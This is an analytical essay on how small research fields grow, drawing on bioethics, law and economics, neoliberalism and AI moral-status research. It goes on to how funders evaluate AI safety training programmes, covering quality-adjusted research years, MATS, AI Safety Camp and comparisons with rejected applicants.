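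The two counts differ mainly because one side expects current methods to fail on much more capable systems, while the other expects at least some to keep working. Researchers could test this gradually by recording which safety methods still work on each new generation of models without major changes. A method that has worked for five generations might still fail on a superintelligent system, but one that needs replacing every year is unlikely to work on such a system.

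A community can also look small because its successful ideas have been absorbed into a larger field. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that a handful joined the mainstream, while work on several others died down. Once researchers across machine learning work on an idea, people may stop counting it as part of the small field it came from.

### Small by choice

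Some communities stay small because their members or funders want them to. Kidd describes an influential 2022 memo that argued a mass movement would lower the quality of AI safety research, and says that grantmakers sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. MATS has acknowledged related risks, including training more people than there are jobs for and training people who end up making AI more powerful. On the shortage of jobs, it pointed out that three of its former participants had started teams or organisations that could employ others.

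Kidd doesn't find the worry about quality convincing. Funders can set high standards for grants, forums can moderate weak posts, and a larger field may achieve more in total even if the average researcher is worse. The last point depends on how good the newcomers are and how much of other people's time they need.

Suppose 40 researchers each produce 10 units of useful work a year, or 400 in total. Sixty newcomers join, and helping them takes up a quarter of the original members' time, which leaves 300 units. If each newcomer produces 4 units, the total rises to 540, although the average falls from 10 to 5.4. If each produces only 1 unit, the total falls to 360. High standards would keep out the second kind of newcomer, but the people best able to apply those standards are often the same few supervisors.

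Fear of spreading harmful ideas can also keep a group small. MIRI and CLR both kept research private partly for this reason, so a talented outsider might never learn enough about it to want to join.

Any research group that fails to grow can say afterwards that it chose to stay small. The claim is more believable if the group set a limit on its size in advance, explained why, and turned away people it could have hired. The group should also say what would make it lift the limit, such as a second supervisor or a safe way to share its results.

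### Scattered groups

Adding people may not help much if they all work on different things. MIRI's Nate Soares suspected that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Each new person able to lead research tended to start a new research direction. In Soares's simple model, every direction takes 30 years to succeed, so starting more of them later doesn't bring success any sooner.

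Pursuing more research directions raises the chance that at least one works. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 23 percent with five directions and 64 percent with twenty. Soares thought it was normal for researchers in a young field to spread out over many directions, but worrying if the solution needed decades of work and there wasn't that much time. Soares had also tried and failed to get several research leaders to pursue one direction together.

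Studies of scientific papers suggest that established fields get past this stage. Bettencourt and Kaiser mapped who had written papers with whom in nine fields. At first the authors form separate groups. Then enough groups become connected for most authors to belong to one network, in which a chain of co-authors links almost any two people. The number of authors at that point varied enormously:

| Field | Authors when the groups joined |
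|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 61 |
| Quantum computing | 171 |
| String theory | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

A few dozen people can therefore be enough, while a few thousand may be too few. The way the number of co-author links grows matters more. In these fields, the number of links was roughly E = aN^α, where N is the number of authors and a and α differ between fields. Each link joins two authors, so the average author has 2E/N = 2aN^(α − 1) co-authors. If α is greater than 1, this average rises as the field grows. For quantum computing, a was 0.38 and α was 1.22, so the formula gives an average of 2.4 co-authors when the field had 171 authors and 5.4 when it had 7,518.

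Bettencourt and Kaiser had earlier found that α was above 1 in virtually all the fields they studied. The exception was cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature. Its α was about 1, which means that new authors did not make the network denser. A scattered network may therefore be a sign of weak claims, although it could also reflect the many separate directions that Soares described.

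As their groups joined, the nine fields also seemed to follow similar mathematical laws, much as different liquids boil at different temperatures but behave alike near the boiling point. Bettencourt and Kaiser call this evidence suggestive because the data near the transition were limited and noisy. Their results imply that a field at this transition looks like a string of close-knit groups, each with a few links to the next.

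A few collaborations between groups could help a scattered research community more than many recruits would. Suppose 40 researchers work in five separate groups of eight, so the largest connected group contains 20 percent of them. Four joint papers, each linking one group to the next, would connect all 40. Recruiting five more separate groups of eight would double the community, but the largest group would contain only 10 percent of it.

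However, joint papers may result from a field coming together rather than cause it. Bettencourt and Kaiser think that a field emerges only once people share questions, concepts and methods. All nine fields they studied did join up, so the study can't show how often scattered groups fail to do so. Co-author records would also omit the forum discussions through which many AI safety researchers exchange ideas.

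A funder could give two groups the same problem and see whether either can use the other's concepts to solve it. This would be better than paying for joint papers, which would probably produce little beyond the papers themselves. An easier check is to ask each group for one result from another group that changed its own research.

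## What has made small fields grow, and was growth success?

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed small, but most of the other fields in Muehlhauser's case studies grew. Their supporters usually used obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and these often worked. It is harder to say whether the founders got what they wanted.

### Bioethics

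Until the 1960s, most people assumed American doctors were the authorities on medical ethics, but doctors showed little interest in it. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left doctors to interpret its ethical principles according to their own consciences. Then heart transplants raised new moral questions, and the public learned of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Many doctors saw ethical debates as a distraction from medicine, but theologians and philosophers took up these debates full-time and began to call themselves bioethicists.

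Foundations and a US government agency for the humanities funded places for early bioethicists to work. The Hastings Center opened in 1969, partly with Rockefeller money. It hired researchers, ran workshops and published what soon became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Muehlhauser estimates the field's early funding at $10 million to $20 million in total from the late 1960s to the end of the 1970s.

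In a 1972 survey of 102 US medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Publishers had seen no market for a textbook on the subject, so *Principles* filled the gap when teachers suddenly needed one. Hospitals changed even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 larger hospitals found ethics committees in 4.3 percent. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting up committees, and by 1985, 60 percent of hospitals had one.

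New medical technology was just as disruptive in Europe, but medical societies there had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated with legal authorities over euthanasia without involving bioethicists in any major decision. This comparison suggests American bioethicists owed much of their influence to doctors' neglect of ethics, which no funder had caused. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without the early money, but that the funders also got lucky.

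The founders succeeded if their goal was to give ethicists a say in medicine. They may instead have wanted patients to receive better treatment, but the figures on teaching can't show whether that happened, because they measure only how widely the subject was adopted. Early bioethicists also tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments, so they may have protected some patients and delayed help for others. When ethics committees were spreading rapidly, researchers could have learned more by comparing patients' experiences in hospitals that set one up early with those in similar hospitals that waited.

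### Law and economics

Law and economics is the use of economic reasoning to analyse laws and court decisions. Suppose a court has to decide whether a factory owner was negligent in not fitting a safety guard. If the guard costs $50 and would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss without it is $100, so the owner should have fitted it.

The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and its early researchers had plenty of easy problems to choose from. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked about getting tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow".

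One organiser, Henry Manne, was responsible for much of the field's early growth. He taught economics to law professors, founded the field's first research centre in 1974 and raised money for the Olin fellowships, which paid for economists to attend law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic jobs. From 1976, Manne's centre also ran a two-week economics course for federal judges at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families invited. Manne asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing the link to antitrust law (the law against monopolies), and all eleven paid. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had taken the course.

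Between 1985 and 1989, the Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to build up the field of law and economics. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes in the field, other law schools felt pressure to keep up.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) later measured the effects of the judges' course in *Ideas Have Consequences* by comparing judges' decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who took it in other years. The course had more applicants than places until the late 1980s and accepted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

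| What they measured | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal court opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations in the short run |
| Votes against labour and environmental regulators | Up by about 16 percentage points |
| Share of convicted defendants sent to prison | Up by about 6 percentage points |
| Statistical language in appeal court opinions | No increase |
| Votes in antitrust cases | Unclear, with only about 100 cases |

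The effect on language faded over time. The result for regulators is also less certain than it looks, because in some versions of the analysis the judges' votes were already shifting before they took the course.

Different supporters of the course would judge these results differently, and a count of the judges trained would not have shown any of them. Conservative funders who wanted less regulation probably got what they wanted. The companies that gave money because of antitrust law may not have, although an earlier study found fewer appeals against the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training. Scholars who hoped to make law more empirical would be disappointed, because the judges adopted economic concepts but didn't use more statistics. The course didn't emphasise criminal law, so the rise in prison sentences was probably a side effect. The rise was smaller, and not statistically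 significant, for drug crimes, perhaps because one of the teachers, Milton Friedman, argued for legalising drugs.

### The Horowitz report

Law and economics succeeded while the rest of the conservative legal movement was still doing badly. The movement had set up law firms region by region, which tied them to local businessmen. Those businessmen tended to abandon their free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies.

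In 1980 the conservative Scaife Foundation commissioned a report from the legal activist Michael Horowitz, according to The Lever. Horowitz criticised nearly everything the conservative legal movement was doing. He called for firms that specialised by issue instead of by region, less dependence on business and more effort to win over law students. He also told funders to stop paying for activities that were easy to measure but ineffective, such as filing amicus briefs, which are written arguments that outside groups submit to a court.

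*The Rise of Conservative Interest Group Litigation* (O'Connor and Epstein, 1983) found that many conservative groups had filed these briefs more and more often since the mid-1970s and considered them an effective way to lobby. A funder who counted briefs would have seen steady progress.

By the 1990s, many conservative foundations had moved their money to the Federalist Society, a network that conservative law students had started in the early 1980s, and to a second generation of law firms. Two of these firms, the Institute for Justice and the Center for Individual Rights, brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them, a record that none of the older firms had come close to matching.

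Daley (2024), in *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement*, argues that the Horowitz report put conservatives on a more successful path than Lewis Powell's famous 1971 memo did. Powell, who joined the Supreme Court soon afterwards, had urged businesses to fight for influence over the courts. Southworth (2025) gives him some of the credit for persuading businesses to pay for the movement's institutions. Neither document could have achieved much unless presidents who shared the movement's views appointed judges. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, Teles describes people learning by trial and error rather than carrying out a grand plan.

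The funders stayed close to the people they supported, relied on their own judgement of them and accepted goals that were hard to measure, rather than replacing the count of briefs with a better number. Teles thinks this approach can work better than precise measures that leave out the most important results. But it can also lead a funder to spend twenty years supporting people who are persuasive but failing. Conservative donors had some protection against that because they paid for a blunt review of the whole movement and acted on it.

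### Neoliberal economics

Neoliberals favour free trade, privatisation and limited government. Their movement began in 1938, when 26 thinkers met to look for a "third way" between socialism and the laissez-faire economics of the 19th century. In 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to develop their ideas. Hayek persuaded many neoliberals and their funders to spend decades winning over academics, journalists and think tanks, and not to expect quick political results.

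A reviewer in 1960 would have found a network of respected neoliberal scholars whose advice most Western governments were ignoring. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Many people blamed the dominant Keynesian economics, and the neoliberals had an alternative ready. By 1980 their view of economics was dominant in the United States and Britain.

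Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for the movement's success may be that its policies benefited large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to spread its ideas and did so aggressively from the 1970s onwards. A programme whose beneficiaries can't fund it should therefore be careful about copying Hayek's strategy. CLR, for example, can't raise money from the future victims of a conflict between AI systems.

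However, a movement can grow without rich beneficiaries. American environmentalists often obstructed big businesses, and most of their support came from individuals and small donors. Even so, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the problems that deserved more government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. Environmentalists were also lucky. A 1969 law, mainly the work of one senator, gave them one of their most useful legal tools, the requirement that US agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. The big environmental organisations had almost no part in passing the law.

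Judged by adoption, neoliberalism was one of the most successful intellectual movements of the 20th century, but it is less clear that its founders achieved their aims. The 1938 group wanted to improve on laissez-faire, and critics could reasonably say that later governments revived much of laissez-faire instead. The movement valued individual liberty, yet one of the first countries to adopt its programme was Chile, then a military dictatorship.

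### The moral status of AI

Some researchers study whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake, for example because they can suffer. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces this field's history for the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that wants the field to grow. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam warned that the "civil rights of robots" might become a problem sooner than people expected. Detailed work remained rare for decades, but then publications increased rapidly.

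Harris suggests several reasons for the increase, including influential publications, the gradual spread of AI and robots, news events and the general growth of academic research. Researchers often seemed unaware of each other's work. In 2010, for example, two philosophers wrote about the moral status of organisms that are partly machines and cited none of the other work Harris covers. In 2022, Harris was still recommending that the field create its own journals, conferences and institutes, so it had grown without much of what foundations gave bioethics at the start.

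Anthropic then took up the subject, announcing a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025. In August it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave and treats Claude's moral status as an open question. The 2025 announcement mentioned a report co-written by the philosopher David Chalmers, so academic research probably had some influence. But chatbots that talk fluently about their feelings would probably have raised the question anyway.

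Harris hopes that moral consideration for sentient AI systems will help prevent suffering on a large scale. Nobody yet knows whether a model that leaves an abusive conversation has avoided any suffering. If today's models can't suffer, the new feature doesn't protect them from anything, although it may help the company prepare for models that can. Growth could even do harm if it led people to make sacrifices for systems that feel nothing. The number of companies with a welfare policy is therefore a poor measure of success. A more informative measure would be whether researchers have found evidence that changes the minds of people who disagree about which systems can suffer.

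### Frickel and Gross's theory

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to explain why some intellectual movements succeed. By a movement they mean a group that pursues a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. They proposed four conditions, the first of which makes a movement more likely to emerge and the others more likely to succeed:

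- High-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas of their time.
- The movement can get resources such as money, jobs and prestige.
- Its members have places, such as university departments and conferences, where they can spend time with potential recruits.
- They present their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of others in the field.

Neoliberal economics and law and economics both fit the theory well. Hayek and the Chicago economists were established scholars who objected to the prevailing ideas, they had rich donors, and Manne's seminars were a good place to win people over. Bioethics fits the first condition (established scholars with objections) less well, because its founders had little standing in medicine. Research on AI's moral status fits the third (places to win people over) poorly, because it grew while many of its researchers didn't know about each other.

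These exceptions don't refute the theory, because Frickel and Gross claim only that each condition makes a movement more likely to emerge or succeed. But that also makes the theory hard to test, especially the fourth condition, because it is easy to decide that a message suited its audience once you know the movement succeeded. A better test would be to describe many fields as they stood after five years, hide what happened next, and ask people to score them on the four conditions. If the theory is useful, the fields that later grew should score higher.

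Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) argues that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of generalisations about helpful conditions. Frickel told Muehlhauser (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, 2014) that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for changing a field. He wanted researchers to compare movements across subjects and countries, because individual case studies can't support general conclusions.

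### How long does a field take to become self-sustaining?

Snodin and Kinniment (2021) compared ten fields that aim to develop a technology, including fusion power and RNA vaccines. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and researchers without relying on a small group of people or funders. For each field and year, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as an early prototype or funders who accept a high risk of failure.

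Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18 years. Fields with fewer than 13 factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year, while those with more than 20 had a much better chance.

All eight successful fields had funding that tolerated failure, of roughly $2 million a year or more, before they became self-sustaining. But the other two, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology and a programme to repair the damage caused by ageing, had also had such funding for at least a decade, so money wasn't enough. Both lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. None of the eight had either problem when it became self-sustaining.

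Conceptual researchers usually have no prototype to build, so quantum computing may be the most useful case for them. It was the only one of the ten fields in which a theoretical result dramatically changed people's view of the field's importance. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer break widely used codes. Snodin and Kinniment judge that the field was self-sustaining two years later. But the US government had a security reason to care about Shor's result, and few results in ethics or AI theory will give a government such a clear reason to act.

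Snodin and Kinniment acknowledge weaknesses in their data. The same person usually judged both a field's factors and the year it became self-sustaining, typically after 10 to 20 hours of research, and may have been tempted to choose a year in which several factors appeared at once. The median of 18 years also excludes two fields that were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. Including them puts the median between 19 and 26 years.

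### Survivorship bias

Drawing lessons only from cases that lasted or succeeded is a mistake called *survivorship bias*. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then faded, let alone get data on them. If they had included ten such fields, only 8 of their 20 fields would have become self-sustaining. They could not then have given a median time to become self-sustaining, because more than half of the fields would never have done so.

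Histories of field-building can mislead if they leave out most of the fields that failed. Suppose funders pay for workshops and fellowships in 100 new fields, and 20 of the fields grow. Historians write about those 20 and about 5 spectacular failures. Someone who reads all the histories will see that 20 of 25 fields grew, or 80 percent, when only 20 percent of the funded fields did. The reader also won't know whether the funding helped, because that depends on how many similar fields grew without it.

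Muehlhauser chose cases partly by how much helpful material was available, so the conclusion that obvious methods often work may be too optimistic. Still, some of the cases are persuasive. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants, worth $451 million, to build up American geriatrics (medical care for old people). Some projects had disappointing results, but Muehlhauser sees little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation. A funder could get a less biased picture by listing every field it supported in one year, say 2005, and finding out what happened to each.

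Workshops and fellowships may reliably make fields grow, but growth is not evidence that a field's claims are true if false claims would have attracted just as many people. In the 1950s the Ford Foundation began paying for fellowships at leading law schools and for liberal legal organisations. The Olin Foundation later used similar methods to support conservative ideas. Both networks grew, although they can't both have been right where they contradicted each other. Frickel gives the example of climate change deniers, who saw the need to organise before climate scientists did and blocked meaningful American policy on greenhouse gases.

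## How is the value of training programmes estimated?

Workshops and fellowships can make a field grow, but a funder also needs to know how much research each one adds. Organisers usually count people instead. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows from its research fellowships and includes twelve testimonials. Kairos, which runs several AI safety programmes, found around 80 participants who had later moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. Organisers can count people within months, but their research may take decades to matter.

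Counting the participants who become researchers can greatly overstate how many researchers a programme adds. Some would have become researchers anyway, some soon leave, and employers might have filled the same jobs with equally good people. Suppose 60 of a programme's 100 graduates get research jobs. If 24 of them would have found such jobs without the programme, and employers would have filled 70 percent of the other 36 jobs equally well, the programme has added about 11 researchers. A head count also doesn't measure how good the researchers are or how important their problems are.

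### 80,000 Hours and its career changes

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, spent years trying to improve on a head count. It counted "significant plan changes", which it first defined as a 20 percent shift in someone's confidence about what to do. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* says that such a shift was hard to measure and that the definition confused causation with attribution. Someone may sincerely credit an adviser with a decision they would have made anyway. The new definition relied on people's own belief that their impact had increased, so it could still confuse the two.

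Staff also rated each change by its importance and added up the ratings to get a total called the "impact-adjusted significant plan change", or IASPC. A typical rating of 1 was for a person who pledged to give part of their income to charity, and a 10 was worth ten of those. At one point, staff valued an average 1 at $7,000 in donations and a 100 at more than $1 million. A few high ratings could therefore dominate the total, and outsiders couldn't check most of them because the details were private.

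80,000 Hours set a target of tripling this total, then abandoned the target. It listed the episode as a mistake that it could have prevented by thinking more about its plans and metrics. In 2019 it replaced the IASPC with two other measures. One estimates the extra years of work that people do on important problems, which 80,000 Hours had come to prefer to counting changed plans. But each round of estimates took hundreds of hours and lagged by years, and raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings.

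The other measure counts people who took a different job or graduate course and who, without 80,000 Hours, would have had at least a 30 percent chance of not making that change. In the organisation's 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said it had increased their impact, but only 266 met this measure's criteria. If each of the 266 had exactly a 30 percent chance of not making the change otherwise, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes (266 × 0.3).

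### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published models that count research instead of people. The models use a unit called the *quality-adjusted research year*, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning at the peak of their career. The work must be as relevant to AI safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make AI systems harder to fool.

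*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60

- s is the weight for the person's role: 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student.
- a is their ability compared with the average machine learning researcher.
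- h is the share of a full working year they spend on research.
- r is the relevance of their topic. Adversarial robustness counts as 1, and trojans (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in a model) count as 10. Topics that CAIS thinks have little to do with safety count as 0.
- p is their productivity compared with their career peak.
- d is the value of research in year t compared with research today. It falls by 20 percent a year.
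- k is the chance that they still work in AI.

The evaluator estimates the value of each participant's outcomes twice, once with the programme and once without it. The average difference, multiplied by the number of participants, is the programme's benefit.

In a simple example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist, and the programme moves their future research from a topic with relevance 0 to one with relevance 1. Without a discount for time, a participant who becomes a scientist contributes 58 years of research, so each participant adds an average of 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. With the 20 percent discount, the 58 years are worth about 2.9 years of research today, and the programme adds about 2.9 QARYs per million dollars.

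The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day course and scholarship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
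| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| *For comparison:* fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| *For comparison:* fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event scores far higher because it cost about $15 per person and is modelled as having a slight effect on many long careers. The evaluators counted roughly everyone who stayed more than five minutes, which gives about half a QARY per person. One reader of the code found this surprising. CAIS didn't conclude that it should fund only social events, partly because a bigger budget wouldn't attract proportionally more people.

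Small errors in the "without the programme" figure can greatly change the estimated benefit. For the trojans prize, the evaluators guessed that contestants' research would have had an average relevance of 5.05 without the prize and 5.15 after it. The lasting benefit would be 50 percent larger than they estimated if the first figure should have been 5.00, and zero if it should have been 5.15. The evaluators acknowledged that their method wasn't robust and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

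### Inputs that change the ranking

The most important choice for a funder deciding between students and professionals is how much to value research now relative to research later. At a discount of 20 percent a year, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, when a student might finish a PhD. For someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth about a quarter of a year done then.

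Suppose a workshop adds one year of research today, and a student course that costs the same adds three years of research eight years from now. The course is better only if the value of research is discounted by less than about 13 percent for each year of delay.

CAIS's argument for a high discount is that early researchers attract others to a growing field. The argument against one is that the best safety research may need AI models and concepts that don't exist yet. The discount matters less when choosing between student programmes, because most of their participants start research at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which includes PhD students and ranks first at very high discounts but joint last at very low ones.

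Relevance has an even larger effect on the totals. A programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible opinions about which topics matter. The models may therefore be more useful for understanding why two funders disagree than for deciding what to fund.

Readers also doubted the comparison rows because they count one year of a scientist's work as 84 years of research. The figure is for a scientist with ten times the average ability who switches to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which makes 100 before small deductions. One reader checked the published code and found every ability setting equal to one instead of ten. Funding a scientist of average ability would give about 17 QARYs per million dollars instead of 170. MLSS would then look slightly better than funding a scientist, instead of nine times worse.

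The evaluators called their inputs "first-pass guesses" and said that most came from a moment's thought, followed by adjustments. The Atlas organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs for their programme. The unit also assigns no value to training lobbyists, officials or anyone else who doesn't do research, so it is unfair to programmes that train them.

### What does a new researcher cost?

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams with a mentor. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research tried to estimate how many of them became researchers because of the camp. Arb surveyed participants from every camp, but only 24 (about 10 percent) replied. It therefore also traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps, whether or not they had answered the survey.

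Of those 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and later published something unconnected with their camp project. Arb excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left 8 people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp had changed nobody else's career, the share would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent.

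Arb settled on an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of participants become new researchers. With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. One of Arb's two middle estimates is $30,000, which assumes a $300,000 budget and a 10 percent share. If the share were 1.6 percent, the same budget would give a cost of about $190,000 per new researcher.

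The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and a co-founder of Arb was among the people who called the camp pivotal. Even so, the checks on 101 careers are better evidence than most programmes have.

Someone who wanted to compare the camp with the CAIS results supposed that each new researcher would do ten adjusted years of research. Ten years for $30,000 is 333 per million dollars, about the same as the undergraduate stipends. A critic replied that at a 20 percent discount even an endless career adds up to only five years. The estimate then shrank:

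| Assumption added | Adjusted years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten adjusted years for $30,000 | 333 |
| Ten ordinary years, discounted by 20 percent a year | 150 |
| Only half become scientists, and the rest count for nothing | 75 |
| They start three years later | 38 |

The last figure is close to the result for funding a PhD student. None of these changes required any new information about the camp.

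An undergraduate who was choosing a career built a calculator in 2026 that gives an even shorter working life. It assumes that a career in AI safety stops mattering once AI reaches human level in general, which under its default forecast leaves someone who graduates in 2029 with 3.6 years. Based on a study of Norwegian universities, it counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and each of the next two as 0.7:

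2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.7 adjusted years

At $30,000 per researcher, the training would produce 57 adjusted years of work per million dollars, before any discount for time. The calculator also assumes that only 30 percent of this work is additional, because someone else might have taken the job. That leaves about half a year per researcher. The 30 percent is a judgement, and the student doubted that anyone could ever measure it.

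Ryan Kidd of MATS says its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to find people who would never have entered. By the same calculator's rough estimate, someone who starts six months earlier works for 4.1 years instead of 3.6 and does 2.1 adjusted years instead of 1.7. That gain of about 0.4 adjusted years is roughly a fifth of what the programme would add by recruiting someone who would otherwise have done no such research. Speeding people up can still be worthwhile, but a programme that does only that shouldn't take credit for their whole careers.

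### Research that does harm

Arb assumed that more AI safety research is good. The lowest relevance rating in the CAIS models is zero, so they can count research as worthless but not as harmful. One commenter on the calculator thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which is also the main complaint about RLHF.

Suppose a programme trains ten people. Eight do one year of useful research each, and the other two speed up dangerous AI enough to cancel three useful years each. The net benefit is 8 − 6 = 2 years. A model that doesn't allow negative values would count the two as zero and give 8 years, while a head count would give 10 people. An evaluator could allow negative ratings and collect them from people with different views, though the raters may not agree on which two participants did harm.

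### What programmes report about their graduates

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 programmes had published. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had chosen its measures of success before a group of participants started, and none had published data on a comparison group.

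These are some of the reported outcomes:

| Programme | Reported outcome | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, earlier alumni survey | 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS | 46% of those asked |
| MATS, 2025 alumni survey | 90–100% of respondents in recent groups work at AI safety organisations | 123 volunteers, no response rate |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 61% working full-time on AI safety within five months | A group of 36 |
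| Nine fellowships | About 80% still in AI safety | 647 public profiles, perhaps a third to a half of alumni |
| Talos | 70% of alumni | 58 of 83 people |
| BlueDot | 25% get "impactful roles" within six months | Not stated |

The figures for the nine fellowships come from *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which Chris Clay based on LinkedIn profiles. He considers the 80 percent figure a rough indication. If the profiles cover 40 percent of alumni, the true share could range from 32 percent, if everyone else has left, to 92 percent, if everyone else has stayed. Clay also found that 21.5 percent of the people in his data had done more than one fellowship, so several programmes may each be claiming credit for the same researcher.

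The 2025 survey has other problems. According to an analysis for MATS, successful alumni were more likely to answer. In the analysis's table, 94 percent of the most recent group are at AI safety organisations and 100 percent are at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily. The written summary names connections and a stronger CV as the main benefits of MATS, but the most common answer in the table is better research skills.

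High success rates may mostly show that a programme selected strong applicants. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that an applicant's existing publications help to predict whether they will publish after the programme. Thomas-Walters notes that 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are among the most likely to have entered the field without the programme.

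Satisfaction surveys are even weaker evidence of a programme's effect, because participants who enjoyed a course still can't observe the career they would have had without it. In one case, more farmers would recommend an advice service than not, but a randomised trial found that it hadn't improved their knowledge of good farming practices, according to NextBillion.

### Comparisons with rejected applicants

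A lottery would be the most reliable way to estimate what participants would have done without the programme. Suppose 240 applicants are good enough for a programme with 120 places, and the organisers draw lots. Eighteen months later, 80 percent of those who got in and 65 percent of those who didn't are working in AI safety. The programme has 96 graduates in the field, but it has added only about 18 of them (15 percent of 120). With groups this small, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. Combining the results of five such lotteries would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

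In a near-cutoff comparison, evaluators compare the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff. This doesn't require a lottery, but it assumes that the two groups were about equally promising. Thomas-Walters suggests doing this with past applicants, since programmes already have their scores and evaluators can find many of their jobs and papers online. Programmes would need a legal basis for using the data, such as the applicants' consent, and most would have to pool their results because each has few applicants near the cutoff.

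The assumption of equal promise seems reasonable at MATS. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, about 120 received offers and 63 more were waitlisted. In three earlier groups, information from applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated participants, so which of two similar applicants ranks higher is probably close to chance. But each mentor ranks their own applicants, so MATS has many small cutoffs instead of one.

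Kidd objects to a lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want the best people. He also expects human-level AI within a few years, which could make accepting a weaker group a serious loss. Thomas-Walters replies that studying past applicants would not take a place away from anyone.

A harder objection is that a few exceptional people may do most of the good. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. A study of applicants near the cutoff would provide little evidence about those three. Thomas-Walters thinks that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Only a lottery that included the strongest applicants would settle whether the training makes a difference to them.

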